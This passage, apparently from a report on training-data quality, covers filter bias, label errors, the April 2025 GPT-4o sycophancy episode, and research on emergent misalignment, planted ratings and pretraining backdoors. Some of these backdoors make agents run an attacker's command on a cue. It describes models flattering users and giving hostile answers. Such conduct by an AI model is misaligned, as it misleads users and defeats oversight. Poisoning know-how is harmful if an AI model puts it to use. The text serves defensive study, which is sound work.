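Classifiers of this kind improve test scores. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters and found that stricter selection generally raised accuracy on school science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the good set itself. The classifier gives higher scores to documents that resemble the good set and differ from the crawl, so it works mainly by removing the worst pages. If the score measured quality in general, the researchers would expect training on high-scoring text to make a model better at predicting low-scoring text, but it didn't do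 so consistently. They conclude that the score mostly captures style and subject.

Filtering as strictly as possible can also make a model worse. In a test for Dolma 3, models with a billion parameters were each trained on 100 billion tokens and scored in bits per byte. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better. On general questions, keeping the top 30% of documents gave a score of 1.031, while keeping the top 5% gave 1.065 because the smaller set had to be repeated about 11 times. Dropping the bottom 40% and repeating the best documents more often than the rest did better than both, with a score of 1.000.

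The team ranked documents within each of 24 topics, so they kept the best 60% of pages even on a topic where every page scored poorly. Ranking the whole crawl together could have removed every page on such a topic.

### Mixing the sources

The last step is to decide how much of each source and topic the model trains on. The Dolma 3 team trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mix, and used the results to predict how any other mix would perform. It then chose the mix with the best predicted average performance, while limiting how often any source could repeat. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the final tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

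The optimised web mix contained far more science and software than the web does. It improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte over the natural proportions, although results on 13 of 54 tasks got worse. Mixes optimised for general questions, mathematics or code each did best on their own target. The choice of tests affects the training data much as the choice of good examples does, and nothing in the optimisation preserves the share of a subject that no test covers.

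### Whose writing the filters remove

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, an English text dataset that Google made from Common Crawl. Google had deleted every page containing any word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. The auditors used software to estimate each document's dialect and found that this rule removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, because the list included words that such pages commonly use.

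Adjusting the count for text length does less damage. The German pipeline in *From Data to Device* (2026) uses the same list but removes a text only if the share of listed words exceeds a limit. One such word in a 2,000-word health article is 0.05% of the text. This helps less with short comments, since one word in a ten-word comment is 10%.

In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as examples of good text. When they ran it on articles from American school newspapers, it gave higher scores to those from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores didn't track how factual a news source was. This is perhaps the most important result for someone trying to remove false statements, because the filter can keep a well-written falsehood and remove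 an accurate but awkwardly written report.

Newer filters still have this problem. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 of them, including some that use a language model to judge each text, and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American English. The GPT-NL team noted that language filters can also remove dialects. These filters can remove the writing of people who switch between languages as well. *PashtoCorp* (2026), for example, discards every document in which less than 70% of the words are in Pashto script.

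*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested whether safety filters for image prompts react to dialect specifically or to any unfamiliar text. It compared prompts rewritten in several dialects with prompts containing typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount. The typing errors hardly affected the filters' decisions. Some dialects changed them substantially, but Indian English changed them very little, so results for one dialect don't automatically apply to others. These filters check users' requests, but the same comparison would work for filters that check training text.

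Quality filtering may not even provide the expected safety benefit. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a quality classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

### The case for filtering less

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, not filtering the training data works best. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually made better predictions when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, even though the test texts came from cleaned or machine-written collections. Smaller models did better with filtering.

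The comparison favours large collections because the models could train on the same text repeatedly. The strictest filter left 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, which a model would have to train on almost 800 times to reach 11 billion tokens. A developer with more good text than it can use would not need to repeat it. Mohri and colleagues estimate from tests with larger samples that raw Common Crawl would start to outperform text cleaned with one standard set of filters at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They still expect filtering to help when computing power is limited.

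*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports a more moderate version of this argument. On one collection, the best share of text to keep grew with the computing budget C, roughly as 0.006 × C^0.14 per cent. With a budget ten times as large, the best share is therefore about 1.4 times as large, and at 10²³ calculations the formula gives the top 10%. On another collection, the recommended share at that budget was 30%.

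Models also tolerate meaningless text well. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added random tokens to the training text of models the size of the smallest GPT-2. The models' prediction error on clean text rose by 0.2% when these tokens made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when they made up 20%. Mohri and colleagues added real web pages with their words in random order. With twice as many scrambled pages as normal ones, a model with 330 million parameters performed slightly better than without them, probably because it could still learn from the scrambled pages which words tend to appear together.

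### Why mistakes are not like noise

Random tokens do little harm because they look nothing like ordinary text, so a model can learn to predict each kind separately. Another result from the scrambled pages supports this explanation. The model's advantage disappeared at the first word of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the rest is scrambled.

A false statement in a normal sentence gives no such signal. Mohri and colleagues accept this and expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents name Copenhagen. They argue that such errors are rare. They had a language model judge whether web pages related to exam questions supported or contradicted the correct answers. For medical genetics, it found an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting documents per question. By the counting rule from the bridge example, that would put about 8% of the probability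 on wrong answers. But textbook subjects are a favourable test, because far more people write about them than about a village bridge or a new medicine.

Patterned noise can also do more harm than the prediction error indicates. Ru and colleagues drew the 5% of noise from a narrow range of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The model's error on clean text was lower than with fully random noise, but a simple classifier built on its output was right in 69.8% of cases, compared with 71.1%. A slightly more complex classifier showed no loss. So tolerance of noise is a reason to relax rules about symbols, spelling and style, but it is little evidence about the effect of false claims that many pages repeat, which quality filters aren't designed to find.

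### Testing a filter before using it

Developers can measure much of a filter's effect by training models with and without it. The number of records removed doesn't show whether a filter helped, as *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) acknowledges about its own pipeline. Its filters kept 2.96 million of 9.65 million records, but nobody trained a model without them, so the report doesn't attribute any improvement to a single filter.

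The basic test is to train two small models of the same size on the same number of tokens, with filtering as the only difference. The developer should repeat the runs with different random starting values to see how much scores vary by chance. Small models often score no better than chance on multiple-choice tests, so the Dolma 3 team used bits per byte for its small runs. It also dropped some yes-or-no tests because the models swung between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no.

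Small training runs tend to overstate the value of filtering. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a model with 80 million parameters never did better on an unfiltered sample of 10 billion tokens than on filtered text, but a model with a billion parameters did after about ten passes through the data. *The FineWeb Datasets* also warns that most of its tests were small. Developers should therefore compare filtered and unfiltered data at two or three model sizes. If filtering helps less as the models grow, the final model may need a looser filter than the small runs suggest.

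Average accuracy can rise while one group of writers loses most of its text. To detect this, the developer sets aside documents from each dialect, region and subject before filtering, and measures how well both models predict them. It also has people read a random sample of what the filter removed from each group, ideally without showing them the scores. Here is an invented example:

| | Standard English | Regional dialect |
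|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 800 (8%) | 310 (31%) |
| Sound documents among 100 removed ones | 25 | 60 |
| Estimated sound documents lost | 200 (2%) | 186 (18.6%) |

The filter wrongly removes only 3.5% of all documents, but it removes good documents in the dialect at nine times the rate for standard English. Reading the removed sample is essential, because the dialect's higher removal rate would have been justified if nearly all of the 310 documents had been spam.

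The developer can also use the sample to decide how to change the filter. If most of the lost documents contain a single listed word, the developer can filter by the proportion of listed words instead. If they score low for style, ranking them only against other documents in the same dialect would keep the best of them, and adding good examples in that dialect to the filter's training data would raise their scores. After each change, the developer should take a new sample that includes documents the looser filter now lets in.

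## Checking labels, ratings and user feedback

Fine-tuning sets are so small that each bad example has far more influence than a bad page in a web crawl. Sixty wrong answers make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 6,000, whereas 60 pages are about two in every 100 million documents of Dolma 3's final mix. Fine-tuning examples also affect behaviour more directly. A forum post with bad medical advice is one of many kinds of text that a model learns to continue in pretraining, but the same advice in a fine-tuning set shows the model how to answer a user.

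Errors in ratings can spread even further because developers often use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then use its scores to train the chatbot on many new questions, including some on subjects that no rater saw.

### Finding wrong labels

A label is a judgement that someone attaches to an item, such as "correct" or "wrong" for a medical answer. The simplest check is to have a second person label a random sample of the items. This person shouldn't see the first labels, because people tend to agree with a judgement they have already seen.

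The raw rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 answers, and each calls 900 of them correct. They agree on 850 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, which is 90% of the total. But two people who handed out the same numbers of labels at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, corrects for this:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

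A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The score here is a mediocre 0.44 because, of the 150 answers that at least one person called wrong, only 50 were called wrong by both. Vague instructions often cause low scores, so the checker should read the disputed items and improve the definitions before blaming the labellers.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) had three experts label answers as correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong, and reported a kappa of 0.86, using a version of the measure for more than two people. That is high, but kappa measures how much labellers agree, so labellers who all follow the same mistaken rule would score a perfect 1. To detect shared mistakes, the checker can mix in some items whose answers specialists have already verified.

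A second label for every item doubles the cost. Confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt and colleagues described in 2021, helps to choose which items to check again:

1. Divide the labelled set into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four parts, have it predict the labels in the fifth, and rotate until every item has a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it. Otherwise the classifier could simply memorise the wrong labels.
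2. For each class, take the items that carry its label and average the probabilities that the classifier gives to that class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count an item as confidently belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold.
4. Compare these confident classes with the labels that people gave.

In an invented set of 1,000 medical answers, the threshold is 0.85 for "correct" and 0.70 for "wrong". Items that reach neither threshold are unclear.

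| Label given | Confidently correct | Confidently wrong | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 540 | 60 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong | 18 | 102 | 80 | 200 |

Among the clear items labelled "correct", 60 of 600 (10%) look wrong. Among those labelled "wrong", 18 of 120 (15%) look correct. Applying these rates to all items with each label gives an estimate of 80 + 30 = 110 label errors. People would first check the 78 clear items whose labels conflict with the classifier's confident predictions. Separate thresholds for each class help because classifiers are often less sure about the rarer class, so a single high cut-off would exclude most of its items.

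The flagged items need human review. When Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ten widely used test sets, reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags, but these still showed that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. If half of the 78 flags here were false positives, the estimate of 110 errors would also be too high. Like the detectors of odd comments, the classifier may flag correct answers that are unusual. It will also miss errors that follow a pattern. If labellers regularly marked confident-sounding wrong answers as correct, the classifier would learn to do the same, and its held-out predictions would match the bad labels.

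### What wrong ratings do to a score

Reward models usually assume that the probability p of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. The gap is

ln(p / (1 − p)).

If people prefer A 90% of the time, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Suppose careless clicks flip 20% of the records at random. A then wins in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the records, and the learned gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, about half its original size. A still ranks first, and would do so as long as fewer than half of the records were flipped.

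Random flips do more harm when the preference is weak. If they shrink a true preference of 55% to 53%, telling it from a tie with 95% confidence takes about 1,070 comparisons, up from about 380. The remedy is to collect more ratings.

More ratings don't help when many raters share the same bias. Suppose that A is accurate, B is wrong but flattering, and some raters always choose B, while the rest choose A 90% of the time. If the first group makes up 20% of raters, A still wins 72% of comparisons, about the same as with random flips. If it makes up 60%, A wins only 36% and the learned gap is −0.58, so training favours the wrong answer. If that 60% had clicked at random instead, A would still have won 66%.

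Agreement scores won't reveal a bias toward flattery, since raters who share it agree with one another. A better check is to give raters pairs of answers in which the accurate one is blunt and the wrong one flatters the user, and count how often they choose the accurate one. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human raters, and reward models trained on their choices, ranked well-written flattery above accurate answers a noticeable share of the time.

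### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In one widely shared example, the model congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

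The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

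Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial was unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win users' approval would probably do well on these measures. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had found that the model felt "slightly" off, but the company gave more weight to the positive user data and launched. It later called this the wrong decision.

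The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this quickly because it still had the old model and didn't first have to find and remove the ratings responsible.

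Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with users who tire of flattery, but others might remain satisfied even if the model pleasantly misleads them for months.

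### Planting a false claim through ratings

The users who liked agreeable answers weren't trying to change the model, but a hostile user might. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated one who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which were planted to promote a false claim about a made-up animal.

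When the main model had to choose between the false statement and a true one, it chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5% before training. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine test of ability would not have revealed the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred of them still produced a rate of 73% when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings.

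When asked an open question about what the animal was, the model mostly did not repeat the planted claim. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were planted, only 16% of its answers included it. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice figures overstate how often planted false facts are likely to appear in answers. The attack worked better on behaviour the model already showed. After the model was trained with 200 planted ratings favouring an insecure way of writing code, 60% of its solutions to open programming tasks contained the flaw.

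These results come from small open models and unfiltered ratings. Commercial developers may discard suspicious feedback, but they rarely publish how. Checking only the reward model's overall accuracy may not be enough. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-Venom* that planted preference data were hard to detect from the reward models' ordinary test scores. Negative opinions about the target were generally harder to plant than positive ones.

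### Narrow wrong answers with broad effects

Wrong examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects they never mention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese summary of the research, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

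In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and asked them 44 questions designed to draw out misbehaviour. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list of ideas with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

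Wrong answers in every field had broad effects, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer who skims a fine-tuning set will mostly catch the obvious mistakes.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after training. One feature, which responded most strongly to toxic speech by disreputable characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the tuned models. A likely explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on bad advice makes the model imitate that character more strongly, including its other habits.

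A language model wrote the wrong answers in these experiments, and all the examples in the main tests were wrong. When the OpenAI team trained on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary labelling mistakes may therefore be less harmful than deliberately bad advice.

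### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and found that misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75% insecure examples. The feature linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. Performance on the subject being taught recovered reliably once at least half the answers were correct. Broader misbehaviour became noticeable in finance, health and law only when more than 75% were wrong, and it never became noticeable in coding. The researchers contradict themselves about the effect of less wrong data. They write in the abstract that 10–25% "dramatically" harms performance on the subject, but in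 the results section they call the effect insignificant. Two of the three also work for Invisible Technologies, which sells AI training services. The 50% figure is therefore weak support for tolerating any particular error rate.

Some models are also more susceptible than others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to size. The low score may not mean that Qwen3.8 is safe, because the training method may have affected less of that model than of the others.

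The same experiments show how a short test can miss damage. After training on insecure code, the models on average showed no misalignment on eight questions that many researchers use, but discriminatory answers rose by 0.18 on the larger benchmark.

### Correct examples as a repair

Wang and colleagues further trained the model they had trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. When they used correct health advice instead, the score fell to 0.5%.

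Later experiments show that such repairs can look more effective than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after 40 safe examples and stayed well behaved through another round of training on bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and more bad advice could misalign the model again.

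The tests may also use the wrong questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good chat answers. Misalignment stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 22.3% when the model was told to answer in a format that resembled code.

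Training on good answers after the bad ones left less hidden damage than mixing the two. After 10,000 good examples, the rate with the code-like format was very low, at 0.41%, but still several times the rate on standard questions. After any repair, testers should therefore write some questions that resemble the bad examples in subject and format.

### Dropping bad examples or correcting them

A checker who removes most of the bad answers from a training set may still leave enough to damage the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the 20% they calculated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.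 Training on only 5% of the examples, or about 295, had roughly the same effect as training on all of them.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting bad training answers with correcting them. A model trained on 6,849 bad medical answers and as many ordinary chat examples had a misalignment rate of 28.5%. Epifano then deleted some of the bad answers or had another model replace them with correct ones.

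| Bad answers treated | Misalignment after deletion | Misalignment after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers left them at 33% of the set, and correcting a quarter left them at 37.5%, yet the corrected set did less harm. A lower share of bad data therefore can't explain the advantage of correction. Rewording bad answers without correcting them brought no clear benefit, so the benefit of correction seems to come from the new content. Correction also improved the model's medical answers much more than deletion did. The main results come from one model and three training runs per condition, although the methods ranked in the same order with a second model and with a set of bad financial advice.

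A short round of further training on correct answers also cut misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, while ordinary chat examples with answers of similar length cut it to 14.9%. This comparison avoids the problem that Rao and colleagues identified. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well, so a developer who can't find every bad example may still repair much of the damage.

To correct a preference record, the checker reverses the choice. Epifano describes an experiment in which Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri reversed the most suspicious records. This reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting them did, but only when they treated the largest number of records. If the checker isn't sure a record is wrong, reversing it risks turning a correct record into an error. Rewritten answers need checking too, since 14 of Epifano's 1,712 replacements still scored as bad advice.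 Deletion is still the right choice for spam and for questions that nobody available can answer correctly.

### Weights and limits for raters

Developers can give less weight to ratings from someone who is unreliable but not useless. If raters make independent mistakes, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability r is ln(r/(1 − r)). A rater who is right on 95% of verified test items gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right on 60% gets 0.41, so the first counts about as much as seven of the second. The test items have to resemble the real ones, because a rater who is excellent at spotting spelling mistakes may be poor at judging medical advice.

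Limiting each user's influence helps protect against planted ratings. If one account supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings and the developer used at most five from any account, that account's share would fall from 10% to about 0.3%. An attacker could get around the limit by opening 40 accounts, so the developer should also look for groups of new accounts that rate the same unusual claim. Neither measure would have prevented the GPT-4o problem if its cause was a mild preference for agreeable answers among many genuine users. To prevent that, the developer would need to score accuracy separately and not let popularity outweigh it.

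### Keeping real disagreement

Some conflicting labels reflect real disagreement, not errors. Suppose 70% of raters belong to one community and 30% to another, and all are asked whether a joke is offensive. If 90% of the first group say no and 90% of the second say yes, 66% of all raters say no. A majority vote would record the joke as not offensive and discard a view that nearly everyone in the smaller group holds. Confident learning might make this worse by flagging the minority's labels as mistakes.

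The checker can tell disagreement from carelessness by giving the same people the same items a few weeks later without showing them their earlier answers. People who contradict themselves are probably guessing or confused by the instructions. If two groups disagree and both give the same answers again, the difference is real, and the developer can keep all the labels and record which group gave each one where privacy rules allow. A model trained on these labels can learn that people disagree about an item, and the developer can then decide openly how the model should respond to each audience.

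This approach suits questions of taste, offence and values. If raters are split 66 to 34 over a factual question, such as the safe dose of a medicine, someone has to look up the answer.

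## Deliberate poisoning of training data and the limits of cleaning

Deliberate poisoning is harder to clean up than accidental contamination because attackers choose the wording and placement of what they plant, so they can make it look ordinary. In the test by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed the filters that follow text extraction, compared with 7.2% of the pages with ordinary comments. The researchers don't consider this difference significant.

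An attacker can also pick a subject with little coverage, such as a village bridge, where a few pages can determine a model's answer. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little text online are more exposed to poisoning for the same reason.

*The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for a particular output, from nontargeted attacks, which make a model worse in general. The two types need very different amounts of planted text.

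### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments on targeted attacks assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of documents instead. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

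Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text. Including repeats and extra runs with more or less data, they trained 72 models. The planted documents were meant to teach a model a harmless backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a certain phrase, called a trigger. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

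To measure the attack's success, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so training on more than 20 times as much clean text gave no protection.

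This is likely because, as with the bridge, clean text dilutes a planted document only if it is relevant to the same prompt. Presumably almost no clean documents contained the trigger, so nearly all the relevant evidence came from the planted ones, however large the collection was. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that remains. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor's success.

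The largest of these models is small by commercial standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Another test made a model switch from English to German, but neither test shows how many documents it would take to plant something subtler, such as slanted medical advice. The researchers also did not give the backdoored models the later training that usually turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language switch slowly weakened.

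They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past crawlers and filters. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts through web comments would succeed. At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

### Whether later training removes a planted behaviour

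In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted behaviour survives later training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted to make the models run an attacker's command when a certain cue appeared. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Each finished model had 32 attempts per prompt, and the attack counted as successful if the model ran the command at least once.

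| Parameters | Success with the stronger cue | Success with the weaker cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived, and it became more effective as the models grew. But 250 documents isn't a general threshold. In a single run with 2,500 planted documents, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the weaker cue.

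The planted company comments showed the opposite trend, with fine-tuning removing more of their effect in larger models. This may be because a preference between two carmakers affects ordinary conversation, which clean fine-tuning reshapes. A rare cue may never appear in the clean data, so the model would not learn a different response to it. The two experiments also differed in planted text, measures and model sizes. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but nobody has shown this by training one.

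Including correct examples in fine-tuning data may give some protection against poisoning. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, tried to corrupt small medical models and found that overwriting facts was ineffective. Other planted examples lowered accuracy on a chosen topic, but only when the training set had no correct examples of that topic. A developer can therefore add verified examples on every subject where a wrong answer could hurt someone, even without evidence of an attack.

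### Medical misinformation that standard tests missed

False medical claims in training data can do harm without any trigger. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alexander Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack on the Pile, a widely used training collection. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8% after they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation.

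That is a small effect from a very small amount of text, though the false articles must have made up far more than 0.001% of the model's training text about vaccines. Carew, who reviewed the study for doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100. The result is less firm than the 250-document one.

The corrupted models did about as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, which NYU Langone, the lead researcher's institution, describes as unexpected. The result is less surprising if few questions cover the poisoned topic. For example, if 5 of 1,000 exam questions concern vaccines, a model that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for random variation. A model may also pick the right option in an exam but make a false claim in a longer answer. Hillel and colleagues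 found the reverse with planted ratings, where the false claim appeared mainly in multiple-choice answers. Testers therefore need to use both formats.

According to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025), neither adjustments after training nor retrieval fixed the problem. The researchers instead checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flagged claims that the graph didn't support.

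AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning the Silent Threat to Medical Market Intelligence and LLMs*, a software vendor's summary, reports that this check caught over 90% of the misinformation, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall R, the share of bad items that a check catches, with precision P, the share of its flags that are right:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If R is 0.90, P is about 0.82, so nearly one flag in five was wrong. In everyday use, where most answers are sound, the proportion of wrong flags would probably be higher, as with the detectors of odd comments. The check also does not change the model, so every answer has to pass through the check.

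### Bias in text that never mentions its target

Checking training data against a knowledge graph works only when the data contains a claim to check, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used models with a planted bias for or against a group to write short stories, computer code and solutions to maths problems. A keyword filter then removed every text that named the group, and another model removed those that referred to it indirectly. The researchers fine-tuned ordinary open models on the remaining texts.

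They tested the models with questions that the given information can't answer, such as which of several people committed a crime. The only correct reply is "unknown". The bias score is

100 × b × (1 − a),

where a is the model's accuracy and b its tendency to choose the stereotyped answer when it does choose someone. After training on the stories, the score rose by an average of 25.2 points in a Llama model, 19.5 in a Mistral model and 16.4 in an OLMo model. Code raised it by 7.9 points on average, and maths solutions by 2.5 at most. The figures for stories and code are mostly the highest reached at any stage of training, so they are on the generous side. But the bias also appeared in free writing. Another model judged 20.4% of the original Llama's answers about religion to be biased, and this share rose by 26.4 percentage points after training on text from a writer with a bias against Muslims.

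A bias seems to shift a model's choice of words slightly, even on unrelated subjects. Each story then pushes the model that learns from it slightly towards the same bias, and the effect adds up over thousands of stories. Maths solutions leave less freedom in wording, which would explain why they passed on almost none of the bias.

The effect also depended on which model generated the text. When that model and the one trained on its text belonged to the same family, bias scores rose by an average of 19.3 points for Mistral and 13.5 for OLMo. With text from a Llama model, Mistral's score rose by only 6.6 points and OLMo's fell by 2.7. Text from a model that the researchers hadn't first trained on bad advice lowered the scores. Most machine-written training text is therefore unlikely to have this effect by accident.

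The experiment exposes a limit of content filters that no better word list can fix. They judge texts one at a time, and here no single text is at fault. General ability tests may not help either. Cho and colleagues report changes of about 0.1 percentage points on three of them. (Changes that small are unusual after fine-tuning, and if the paper's table actually shows fractions, one score fell by 12 points.)

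The team also tested a way to screen a whole dataset. For each text, a program calculates

w = ln p(text, given a biased statement) − ln p(text),

which shows how much more probable the text becomes when the model first reads, for example, that a religious group is dangerous. It averages w over the dataset and repeats the calculation with 20 neutral statements of the same grammatical form, such as one about volcanoes. If the average for the biased statement is more than three standard deviations above the neutral ones, the program flags the dataset.

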